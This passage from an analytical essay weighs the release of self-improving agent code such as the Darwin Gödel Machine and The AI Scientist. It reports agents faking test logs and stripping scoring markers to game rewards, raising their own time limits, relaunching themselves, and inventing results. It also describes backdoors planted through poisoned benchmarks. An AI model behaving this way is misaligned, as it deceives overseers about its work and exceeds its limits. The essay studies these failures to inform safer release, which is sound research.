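DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about three months after Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A person whom Anthropic had banned could then have used R1 to get within two points of Sonnet's score on this one benchmark. The lag may well be longer on harder or less popular tasks, which open-weight developers have less reason to train for. But an assessment of a scaffold will soon be out of date if it assumes that users will always depend on a commercial provider.

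### Are models and money the real bottleneck?

One could object that publishing a scaffold, a few thousand lines of Python, changes very little because the scarce things are strong models, computing power and the money to pay for both. Several of the results above support this view. Changing the model improved performance on Polyglot more than two generations of scaffold changes could have been expected to. OpenHands gained almost six points by making five attempts instead of one, which anyone willing to pay five times as much can do.

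On the other side, scores vary widely when the model is held fixed and the scaffold changes. *Satori-SWE* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33.6% in SWE-agent, 46.2% in AutoCodeRover, 50.8% in Agentless and 53.0% in OpenHands. Anthropic released two versions of that model and the list doesn't separate them, so the lowest figure may partly reflect the older version. On the official leaderboard, EPAM, a software company, scored 39.6% with a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent in October 2024, 55.4% in December and 62.8% the following February. Engineering around one named model added 23 points in four months, about as much as the "tools" entry gained from moving to Claude 4 Sonnet. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark also concludes that the scaffold determines the score as much as the model's raw ability does.

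*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, on AI research itself. In Weco AI's system, AIDE², an outer agent repeatedly rewrites the code of an inner agent, which has to improve programs for machine-learning and optimisation tasks. Every version of the inner agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, so it can't score higher by spending more. The outer agent keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on data that the inner agent never sees. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

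Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. They compared it with the stripped-down agent the search started from and with the research agent Weco's own engineers had developed over two years.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final evolved agent | Weco's hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests, performance score) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
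| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions, mean percentile) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases, mean improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

As with the DGM, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. On FML-Bench, the search gained 4.9 points over its starting agent but only 0.3 over the hand-built one, a difference well within the noise. The large advantage is in weather forecasting, a field that neither the search nor Weco's engineers had optimized for. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single task with three runs per agent, but it suggests that an evolved scaffold might have a large $\Delta$ in fields where few people have built good scaffolds by hand. SWE-bench is close to the opposite extreme, with more than a hundred submissions.

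Swapping models gives the most direct evidence on the bottleneck. On ALE-Bench, Google's cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the evolved scaffold, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting scaffold on the same budget of $20 per run. The better scaffold more than made up for the weaker model, though the difference is just under two standard errors. The starting scaffold also had an obvious defect. It pasted the full history of the run into its prompts, and at this budget 48 of its ALE-Bench runs ended early because the text no longer fitted in the model's context window. On MLE-Bench the effect was smaller, and Fable 5 did about equally well in both scaffolds.

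The repair of that defect shows why it is hard to treat code and money as separate limits on what a user can do. The evolved agent sends the model a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. Since model providers charge by the length of the text, a user on a fixed budget can try more solutions. Good scaffold code is therefore most valuable to people who have some money but not a lot.

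Finding such code is still expensive. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent is better at improving agents than the hand-built one, as it would have to be for recursive self-improvement to accelerate. Each agent ran three new searches of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the hand-built one, but the runs varied too much to show whether either was better. The researchers say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive, and they expect loops like theirs to shift part of the bottleneck from engineers' effort to computing power.

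How much a release helps therefore depends on the recipient's computing budget and engineering staff. Someone with a large computing budget and few engineers gains from the search code, because the search does work that engineers would otherwise do. Someone who lacks both gains from a finished agent, which needs no search, but could already use OpenHands for ordinary programming. A well-funded laboratory with its own engineers probably gains least, since it could have written the code itself.

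Costs have also fallen since the DGM's run. Live-SWE-agent, which appeared in November 2025, skips the long search and lets an agent modify itself while solving a problem. Its developers report average costs of $0.68 per problem with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and $0.05 with GPT-5-mini, compared with nearly $6 per SWE-bench task for a DGM agent in 2025. With newer models and cheaper methods, the $22,000 cost of a DGM search is a weak barrier for anyone who can wait a year or two.

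### How quickly other groups arrive at the same method

If others would have built the same system within weeks, publishing it mainly changes when people get it. The DGM comes close to this case, because a separate team built a similar system, SICA, and neither team needed the other's code. Robeyns and colleagues published SICA in April 2025, about a month before the DGM, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as concurrent work. Zhang's team took its leaderboard figures on 16 April 2025, which is a small piece of evidence for this description because it means they were already writing up their results in the month SICA appeared.

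The coincidence is not very surprising, because by early 2025 anyone could rent a model that edited code competently, and SWE-bench provided a ready-made way to score the results. Earlier papers, such as the one on Gödel Agent, had already proposed that an agent could rewrite itself. The remaining work was design, and the two groups made different choices. Judging by the control experiment that imitated SICA's rule for choosing parents, the DGM's rule added about ten points on SWE-bench. If Zhang and colleagues had released nothing, the public would still have had a self-improving coding agent in the spring of 2025, though perhaps a weaker one.

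Srikanth and colleagues mention two later systems that refined the idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants do, and HyperAgents lets an agent rewrite the procedure that proposes the rewrites. Both followed the DGM within about a year. HyperAgents shares some authors with the DGM, including Jenny Zhang, the first author of both. Other people built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but they could read the DGM paper and run its code. Its timing is therefore better evidence of how fast a published idea spreads than of how soon someone would have had the idea anyway.

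AlphaEvolve is the better test of withholding code, because Google DeepMind described the method without publishing the code. Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve, a similar open-source program, before the end of 2025, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve came four months after the AlphaEvolve white paper. A detailed written description seems to be enough to build a similar program. Srikanth and colleagues, for example, describe their final agent in enough detail for a competent programmer to turn the description back into code. The agent chooses among five named strategies with a standard formula, returns to its best solution every five steps to try a different strategy on it, and starts warning the model about recurring errors once 15% of its attempts have bugs.

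It is harder to establish how good the rebuilt versions are. Srikanth and colleagues report an FML-Bench comparison of six public agents, including OpenEvolve and both versions of The AI Scientist. Weco's hand-built agent outperformed all six, but the margins between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between runs. These results suggest that OpenEvolve is a working research tool, but they can't establish whether it equals AlphaEvolve, which was not in the comparison. Google also ran AlphaEvolve with its own models, in its own data centres and on engineering problems that outsiders have never seen, and rebuilding the code doesn't provide any of these. Outsiders lacked a well-supported version of the method for an estimated four months, until ShinkaEvolve, but Google's results with it could stay out of reach for much longer.

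## What can go wrong when other people run the code?

Anyone who downloads or rebuilds a self-improving agent runs programs that a language model wrote and that usually nobody has read. Even a well-meaning user can have an accident if one of those programs does something destructive that nobody asked for. A flaw can also stay in the agent's code and pass to the versions built from it, and a malicious user can give the system a harmful goal. Developers have recorded accidents in their own experiments, and researchers have produced lasting flaws in tests, but the concern about deliberate misuse rests mostly on argument.

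### Accidents in the developers' own experiments

In the original paper on the AI Scientist, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) report that the system misbehaved several times before its release. In one run, it wrote an experiment file that launched the system again, and the number of running processes grew until someone stepped in. In another, it changed the training code to save a copy of the network after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the code faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries, and so ran code written by strangers.

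Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 episodes of unexpected AI behaviour, print a later account by the same team together with the code changes themselves. The time limit was two hours, and the edit raised it to four. (Two of the AI Scientist's developers are among the collection's authors, so this is the same testimony in more detail and not an independent check.)

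Nothing in these episodes suggests a plan to escape control. Allowing more time is an obvious fix for an experiment that times out, and human programmers also write scripts that restart themselves by mistake. The developers noticed the problems themselves. The runaway processes were hard to miss, and the system keeps copies of the files it executes, so the developers could read the edits afterwards. The team considers such edits easy to spot and patch at current levels of capability.

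The system's freedom to alter its surroundings sometimes helped. The researchers had forgotten to create an output folder in one of their templates, and the system found and fixed the mistake in every run that produced a paper. A tighter sandbox might have prevented some of the accidents, but a system that could not alter its surroundings at all would have been less useful.

Some accidents damage the results instead of the computer. An early prompt told The AI Scientist to always include ablation studies, and the system sometimes invented a whole table of results when it had not run any. Lu and colleagues fixed this by instructing it to report only results it had observed. The system still often made up other details, such as the hardware used. Lu and colleagues advise readers not to take the scientific content of the papers it generates at face value.

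The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) produced a similar falsehood about its own work. Sakana AI describes a case in which the agent should have run unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves correctly. Instead, the model ran no tests and wrote a log that looked like the output of a test run in which everything had passed. The model read this fake log at later steps, so it went on as if its changes had passed the tests.

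The researchers tried to use the DGM to stop agents from faking tool use, by scoring them on how rarely they did it. The scoring program relied on markers that showed when a tool had really run. Many agents did fake tool use less often. Others removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone, and one got a perfect score this way. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

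The researchers caught the cheating by reading the DGM's archive, which records every change to every agent. From the score alone, they would have concluded that the experiment had succeeded. A user who runs the search and keeps the top-scoring agent without reading its changes could easily pick the one that cheated.

None of these accidents hurt anyone outside the laboratory. They wasted some computing time, used a lot of disk space and produced a few false results. Zhang and colleagues say they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the DGM's agents. A similar accident could do more harm, depending largely on where it happens.

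### Why the safeguards stay behind

Lu and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that The AI Scientist had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code". In an account published by Dharna and colleagues, the team says it ran the system in "a controlled sandbox". These statements can both be true if the researchers isolated their own machines but did not build that protection into the program. In that case, the released code would not have included the sandbox the researchers used. The 2024 paper advises users to build their own, with a container, a storage limit and no internet access except to a database of scientific papers.

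The DGM comes with a container, but Zhang and colleagues also imposed strict time limits and restricted network access in their own experiments. Another user can drop any of these precautions, often for a sensible reason. For example, an agent that can't reach the internet can't install a missing package, so a user may open the connection to get a stalled run moving.

The choice of machine matters just as much. A runaway process on a rented server that holds nothing else costs some money, but on a laptop with saved passwords or a shared university cluster, it can expose or destroy other people's work. Even a well-resourced developer's containment can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident, which did not involve released self-improving code, in a report that August.

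Users also choose the objective. The DGM's developers confined it to well-known coding benchmarks, and it still cheated on the one test they wrote themselves. Someone who adapts the code to a new purpose has to write a new test, with loopholes that nobody has looked for yet. Alex Novikov, who worked on Google DeepMind's FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that systems of this type are particularly prone to reward hacking. In FunSearch, a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. One of those programs found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier.

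The model is the first part to change. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) describes a security study that ran the released DGM code but replaced its original models, mainly to save money. By then, Anthropic had deprecated one of the original models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers' assurance about malicious behaviour covered only the models they had used, so it is already out of date.

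A better model may also find loopholes that a weaker one missed. Dharna and colleagues give an example from NetHack, a dungeon game in which an agent had to travel several levels down to find a character called the Oracle. An agent trained with rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, far more often than expected. It had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every creature's appearance change at random. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the scoring program counted a success. Earlier algorithms had run in the same environment without finding this trick.

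A release therefore adds to the risk of accidents by increasing the number of runs and by moving many of them to less protected places. If each run has a small probability $p$ of going badly wrong, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent runs does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each run, a team that made 50 runs would have about a 5% chance of seeing the failure. If each of the 1,167 early forks of The AI Scientist led to one run, the chance that somebody would see it would be about 69%. Both the failure rate and the one run per fork are assumptions, but the arithmetic shows why the absence of failures in the laboratory is poor evidence that rare failures won't occur after release.

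### Flaws that persist through later versions

The DGM builds each agent from an earlier one, so a flaw that doesn't lower the score can remain in the code indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark doesn't measure safety, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations while the code grows too complex for people to follow. Their experiments ran for 80 iterations on coding tasks and were not designed to detect a decline in safety.

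In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, but after each attempt the agent condensed its experience into written strategies. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Adding the strategies reduced its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%.

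After the three rounds, the agent no longer refused 45.6% of the requests, but fewer than half of these attempts succeeded. Part of the effect may come from filling the prompt with advice on completing coding tasks, which could make a model treat any request as another task to complete. This would make little difference to a user, since a self-improving agent collects this kind of advice.

Shao and colleagues also found that, among agents that retrain their models, every model trained on data it had generated itself became less safe. In a run of 200 training steps, with safety tested every ten steps, the decline was gradual. They also report that agents that build their own tools created and reused tools with potential security holes in more than 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. These two figures are less informative about self-improvement,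 because they measure how careless the agents were, not how much worse they had become.

The closest test for changes to program code comes from another team. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that decide whether an action is permitted. (The lead author, Yunbei Zhang, is not the Jenny Zhang who led the DGM work.) Every program was correct at the start, and the aim was usually to make it more efficient.

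A sound improvement can become unsafe later. In one example, a program checks the user's permission before every protected action. A model speeds it up by storing the result and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The faster program passes all the tests. Later, the service starts to allow delegated permissions, which someone further up the chain of delegation can withdraw without changing the token. The faster program then keeps acting on withdrawn permissions, while the original still works because it checks before every action.

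In the main experiment, three models each produced 24 chains of successive rewrites, and the researchers introduced a new rule of this kind after four generations. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to make the opposite mistake, failing to complete permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the original programs remained correct.

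A follow-up experiment ran 48 histories using parts of OpenEvolve and the DGM's published, unmodified functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. After the rule changed, whenever the running program was unsafe, the archive also contained a correct one. But the system ranked programs by their scores under the old rule, and in 22 histories it kept the unsafe program running to the end.

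| How the system chose the program to run | Rewrites | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 60 | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Scores refreshed after the rule change | 60 | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Old scores | 100 | 22 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Fresh tests of the same archive | 100 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

All 22 of these failures came from GPT-5.6 Sol's programs, but the problem also occurred with Sonnet. In a separate test on Casbin, an open-source tool for managing access rights, old scores left an unsafe program in place in 12 of 24 histories with Sonnet. Fresh tests removed the unsafe program in all 12.

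Detecting a failure did not always stop it either. Under one common rule, the current program stays in use if neither it nor any proposed replacement passes the tests. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues tested this rule without changing what the programs had to permit. They took 42 programs that other models had broken while rewriting them, and asked GPT and Sonnet for two repairs each. In 6 cases with GPT and 8 with Sonnet, nothing passed, so the rule kept the unsafe program running. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14 cases.

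Programs can therefore become unsafe, and stay in use, even when the permission rules stay the same. The 22 lasting failures in the DGM-based experiment did follow a rule change, but the researchers made that change on purpose, so 22 in 48 is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in practice. The finding still applies to released code, because a new user's environment almost always differs from the developers'. An evolved agent's scores come from someone else's tests, and the user needs to repeat those tests under local conditions before relying on the agent. Retesting does not have to mean losing the improvements. Two of the safer procedures in the study ended with fully correct programs that still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests.

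An attacker can also plant a flaw on purpose. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, could secretly insert a back door into other programs and into new copies of itself. Roesner and Kohno asked whether a self-improving agent could spread a planted flaw in the same way. They tested the published code of the DGM, SICA (the similar agent from early 2025) and Hyperagents, assuming an attacker who controls only a benchmark on which the agent practises.

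The attack worked in some conditions. After practising on a poisoned benchmark, later versions of the agents wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks that contained no sign of the attack. Hyperagents, for instance, often skipped a standard security check on web connections. The flaw often survived further rounds of self-improvement on clean benchmarks, and in some cases even on a benchmark about security. A container does not protect against this, because the user takes the insecure code out of it and uses it.

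However, the attack failed with many combinations of flaw, benchmark and model, and it failed against the DGM as published. It worked on the DGM only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote one of the system's internal prompts, which their imagined attacker could not do. The DGM's developers had worded the original prompt to ask for general improvements to the agent, partly to discourage overfitting to the benchmark. Any user might rewrite that prompt for an innocent reason, such as getting improvements suited to their own projects, and would have no way of knowing that the original wording also protected them.

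Newer designs may give flaws another way to spread. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can edit itself after comparing its own attempt at a task with that of an agent from a different line of descent. This is meant to pass on useful habits, but a harmful habit that raised the score could presumably spread the same way. Deleting the line in which it began might therefore not remove it.

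Releasing the code mainly makes this kind of harm harder to correct. A laboratory that finds a flaw in its own archive can delete the affected agents. Once others have copied the code and evolved it further, the original developers can repair their own repository and publish a warning, but they can't fix or delete the agents descended from it and may not know who has them.

### Deliberate misuse

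The developers name three main ways someone could abuse their systems: flooding journals and conferences with generated papers, writing harmful software, and running dangerous experiments in automated laboratories.

The risk of a flood of AI-generated papers has the most evidence behind it, at least for feasibility. Lu and colleagues generated hundreds of papers in about a week, largely on a single server with eight graphics processors. Yamada and colleagues found with their workshop submissions that quality is less of an obstacle than it was. At $20 to $25 per paper, one person could match that workshop's intake of 43 papers for about $1,000.

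The team had people pick out the best papers, and a spammer who skipped that step would have a lower success rate. But even bad papers can overload reviewers if they take time to reject. People can already produce fake papers with an ordinary chatbot, but the released program adds real experiments, code and plots, which make a weak paper harder to dismiss at a glance. The companies that run the models are also unlikely to stop this misuse, since a request to write up an experiment looks legitimate.

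The evidence that people could use these agents to make harmful software is indirect. Sakana AI warns that The AI Scientist could produce a dangerous computer virus if someone asked it for new and interesting software. A malicious user of the DGM would need a suitable test and a model that doesn't refuse to take part. The fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured suggests that self-improvement could make refusals less likely, even by accident.

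Such a user also depends less and less on a commercial provider. Liu and colleagues, who have published their code, improved only the scaffold around Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and raised its score on the Polyglot programming exercises from 50.8% to 93.3%. Success at these harmless exercises doesn't establish that the agent could write effective malware, and neither developer team reports an experiment in which its system did. Other capable coding agents were already public, so the added risk from this code is probably small at present.

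Dangerous laboratory work would be the most serious of the three and has the least evidence. Lu and colleagues imagine a user who asks the system for novel biological materials and connects it to a "cloud lab", where robots run experiments on request. The system could then create a dangerous virus or poison before anyone intervened. In their scenario the user means no harm, so the result would be as much an accident as a misuse. But somebody would first have to connect the system to a laboratory, supply a model that knows enough biology, and get the order past any checks the laboratory has.

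In describing these dangers, neither team cites a case of someone using its repository for them. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who download the code don't have to tell the developers what they do with it. A conference that receives a machine-written paper, or a company that finds malware on its network, may be unable to tell which program produced it.

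## What do researchers gain from open code?

Published code also lets people outside a project check the developers' claims and try to improve the system. "Reproducing" the work can mean several things, each of which requires different parts of a release.

| Activity | What it can establish | What the release must include |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same experiment | Whether the reported result happens again | Search code, prompts, settings, evaluation harness and access to the same model |
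| Testing the claim independently | Whether the system does what its developers say on a new task | A working program that runs with some available model |
| Inspecting the code and logs | How the system produced the published result | Source code, prompts and complete run logs, but no model |
| Building a variant | Whether a change makes the system safer or better | Search code, evaluation harness, a usable model and permission to alter the code |

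### An independent test of The AI Scientist

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of the AI Scientist on a topic of their own, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). They wrote a small template that trained a standard recommendation algorithm on a public set of film ratings, supplied two example ideas, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. A third-year bachelor's student did all the programming. Installation took about five hours, and the template took another 15.

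The AI Scientist proposed ten more ideas and labelled all twelve as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique. Beel and colleagues think its literature search matched keywords without understanding the papers.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix. Its edits were also small. The first round added an average of 529 characters to a program of 6,260, and later rounds added far fewer.

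Some of the experiments that ran were flawed. In one, the system was supposed to compare four settings of a method for testing models, but it used the same setting throughout. It also failed to rerun the standard method, so the new method looked more accurate than the standard one, which its design makes impossible. In another, the system claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen.

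The seven resulting papers had a median of five references, and only five of their 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

They also considered Sakana AI's figure of about $15 per paper realistic, since their own model fees came to $42, or $6 per paper. Those fees don't include the 25 hours of human work or the time spent on installation.

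The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. It also rejected nine of ten papers by human authors, four of which human reviewers had accepted. In the *Nature* article, by contrast, the reviewer was too lenient. Ten papers is a small sample, and the reviewer that Beel and colleagues tested could read only text. Still, the disagreement suggests that the reviewer's strictness depends heavily on the version, the model or the papers.

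The evaluation used one topic, one dataset, one template and one model from 2024. It is good evidence that the released program did not work reliably outside its developers' examples, but it can't show how well the program would do with a 2026 model. Beel and colleagues published their template and a container, so someone else could run that test. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares both versions of The AI Scientist with two other systems, but it relies on AI models as reviewers, and they may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the papers.

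### The dispute over templates

Sakana AI wrote in its technical report that version 2 "eliminates the reliance on human-authored code templates". In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, the blogger lovkush checked this claim against the code in the week of the release.

The first prompt in the report's appendix tells the model to make sure its proposal can start "from the provided codebase". In the repository, the blogger lovkush found that the program for generating ideas did insert existing code into the prompt, probably two files of generic code for loading data and training a network. lovkush concluded that the claim was literally false, but that the human-written code mattered much less than in version 1, where each template contained a complete experiment on a specific question. lovkush also warned that this was a quick reading and might be mistaken.

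The prompt may be a leftover, in which case it wouldn't prove that the workshop papers depended on a human-written codebase. Sakana AI had evidently reused some old code, because the same program had a default setting named after a version 1 template that appeared nowhere else in the new repository. The repository had no complete example run that could settle the question, but logs from the runs behind those papers would show what code the model received.

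lovkush also noticed that Sakana AI's warning about version 2's lower success rate appeared on GitHub but not in the announcement or the technical report. Here the release gave readers a more accurate picture than the publicity did.

### What logs can show

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) identifies four common failures in AI systems that write papers: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting favourable results after the fact. Readers may notice an unsuitable benchmark from a system's paper alone, but they generally need a record of the results the system left out to detect selective reporting.

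For this reason, Beel and colleagues want AI-generated studies to come with logs of the prompts, code changes and abandoned runs. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that improves scaffolds and keeps such records. For each round, it saves the proposed changes, the reasons for accepting or rejecting them, the tasks on which the agent got worse, and the raw record of each attempt. A reader can use these files to reconstruct any decision in the paper. Records are most reliable when the surrounding program writes them automatically, since the DGM's model once faked a test log.

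Checking logs also costs much less than running the agents again. *RECLAIM* (2026) presents a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and it releases complete records of the runs and the grading rubric. Someone who disagrees with the grading can therefore regrade the same runs without paying for new ones.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers published each solution together with the program that verifies it, so anyone can confirm that a solution is correct without running the agent or reading its logs. This method works only when a program can check the answer, and the published solutions reveal little about how often the agent fails.

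### What the published evidence supports

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined whether papers on recursive self-improvement report the experiments that their claims require. In October 2026 they searched the arXiv preprint archive for papers with that phrase, or a close variant, in the title or abstract. Of 173 records, 114 described an improvement loop that someone had run and evaluated. The main results concern the 90 studies that call their own system recursive self-improvement. (Zihan Chen, the first author, is not the Chen who led the survey of 1,250 papers.)

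The audit matches each claim to the experiment that could support it.

| Claim | Evidence required | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks that played no part in selecting it | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains build up over several rounds | Separate tests at different rounds | 27 of the 45 that make the claim |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two full runs, each with a separate test | 20 of 90 (22%) |
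| The system gets better at making improvements | Earlier and later improvers start from identical systems with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that make the claim |

The experiment in the last row, called a swap test, bears most directly on recursion. In MetaRSI's swap test, the original improver worked on one copy of a system and the updated improver worked on another copy. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

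Most of the 26 studies report some other comparison, often between a run in which the improver can change and one in which it can't, as in the DGM's control experiment. This comparison tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but it doesn't isolate the improver's skill, because the two runs produce different agents to work on. Suppose any improver can add 10 points to agent A and 80 points to agent B. If an early improver worked on A and a later one on B, the later one would look far better even though the two were equally good, and repeating the same experiment would not resolve this.

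Nor does a list of accepted changes prove that a system is improving. Suppose a loop tests $N$ proposals, none of them better than the original, and accepts each one whose noisy score beats the best so far. If the errors are independent, the expected number of accepted proposals is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i}$$

Under these assumptions, chance alone would be expected to produce 4.2 accepted changes from 99 proposals. Weco AI's AIDE² kept seven of its 99 rewrites, which is not far above that. The separate benchmark results are therefore much better evidence for AIDE² than the number of accepted changes. AIDE² also used a proper swap test to check whether the evolved agent was better at making improvements, but the result was inconclusive.

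In 24 of the 114 studies, the developers' own experiments showed gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. In A-Evolve-Training, the closest published example of a closed loop, the score that guided the search reached record highs, but the result it was meant to predict did not improve. In AIDE², one evolved agent modified a held-out scoring script.

Zihan Chen and colleagues also assessed several well-known systems. They found that the DGM's main reported score came from tasks that had guided the search, and that its tests were only partly separate from selection. SICA had no separate test. Hyperagents, the successor to the DGM, had both separate tests and repeated runs, but its transfer experiment moved the task-solving agent along with the improver, so it did not cleanly test the effect of swapping the improver alone.

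A weakness of the audit is that an AI assistant did most of the initial coding. When a human independently coded 30 of the studies, a third reader settled 177 disagreements between the two and sided with the human in 174. Among the studies in this sample presented as recursive self-improvement, only 45% had a fully separate test of the final system, compared with 60% in the audit as a whole, so the 60% is probably too high. Repeated runs were also rare in the human-checked sample, at 14%.

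The audit doesn't show how many studies released their code or logs, because none of its criteria covered this. An experiment's absence from a paper doesn't mean it failed, since the researchers may never have tried it or may have left it out.

Open code lets outsiders fill some of these gaps. With the DGM's released code, another team could have the starting agent and an evolved agent each improve a copy of the same system on the same budget, then compare the results on new tasks. Both agents would need to use the same model, but it wouldn't have to be the original one.

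### Building a safer or better variant

Several later systems build on the DGM's design. The Mendel Gödel Machine, by Liu and colleagues, lets an agent compare its own attempts at different tasks and learn from other lines of descent. The archive already contains these attempts, so comparing them requires no extra testing.

Zihan Chen and colleagues report a large gain on Polyglot, but they measured it on the 60 exercises that had guided the search. They report that the evolved scaffold also gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two benchmarks not used to evolve it. A scaffold evolved with the earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

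*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by Alex Iacob and colleagues, is more relevant to safety because it changes how the system measures success. The DGM uses a fixed benchmark, but Iacob and colleagues let the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. A system that selects its own evaluators could select lenient ones, so they accept a new evaluator only after checking it against fixed labels or human judgements that the system can't change.

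Agents whose evaluators could change did better than agents with fixed evaluators when both had equal budgets. But the panels that scored the final writing and mathematical-proof agents included graders that the system itself had evolved. When the researchers removed the system's grader from the proof panel, the evolved agent scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 scored by an agent that people designed.

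Zihan Chen and colleagues show how a shared grader can distort a result. Let $b$ be the amount by which the grader used during the search overrates a system, and let $\lambda$ be the share of this error that the final graders repeat. The final test then overstates the average gain by

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[b(S_{\text{final}})-b(s_0)\right]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting system and $S_{\text{final}}$ the final one. If the search makes its grader overrate the system by another 10 points, and the final graders repeat half of that error, they add 5 points that the system hasn't earned. Checking new evaluators against fixed labels can keep the evaluators accurate, but the final score still needs an independent grader. The researchers also did not report the repeated, separately tested runs that would show whether the gains recur.

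Researchers could reproduce this idea from a good written description. An experiment by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues would have been harder to do that way. They used the DGM's published functions and found that outdated scores could keep an unsafe program in use. They held the editing procedure fixed so that any difference in safety would come from the selected program, and they stated which published systems they had run and which they had only read. If they had rebuilt the DGM from its paper, a critic could have blamed the failures on the rebuilt version.

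### Why an exact rerun is rarely possible

Even with complete code, a rerun won't repeat the original experiment step by step. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can lead to a different edit and then to a different series of agents. *RECLAIM* notes that its agents also work on a live machine, so a new run can't match the old transcripts turn by turn. *Infinity Machine* likewise expects new proposals from every rerun, and it reports only one sequence of sessions per problem.

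Researchers can account for randomness by running the search several times and comparing averages, but this is expensive. At the original prices of about $22,000 for the DGM's SWE-bench search and $10,000 for its cheaper control, three runs of each would cost about $96,000. In the audit, 73% of studies report a single run of the loop or don't say how many they did.

Open code lets other researchers repeat an experiment, which is useful because a single good result can be misleading. When the developers of a system called Athanor scored 23 of the best candidates more than once, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) did not repeat every accepted experiment because the team lacked the budget. The team released the agent's research log and the data behind the figures but, as some teams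 do, delayed part of the release, withholding the full training code until acceptance to keep the submission anonymous.

Losing access to a model is harder to overcome. Providers usually shut down a deprecated model after a notice period. Once that happens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outsiders can no longer repeat the DGM's main searches exactly.

Rerunning the code with a different model tests whether the method works more generally. This is often the more useful question, but a failure is hard to interpret. STOP, an early program that improved its own code-improving procedure, got better results by doing so with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A researcher with only the weaker models could have wrongly concluded that the original result was false.

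Developers who use an open-weight model avoid this problem, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. Liu and colleagues used one to evolve their main agent, so other researchers could repeat the search with the same model years later, though the individual steps would still differ between runs.

### Company figures that outsiders cannot rerun

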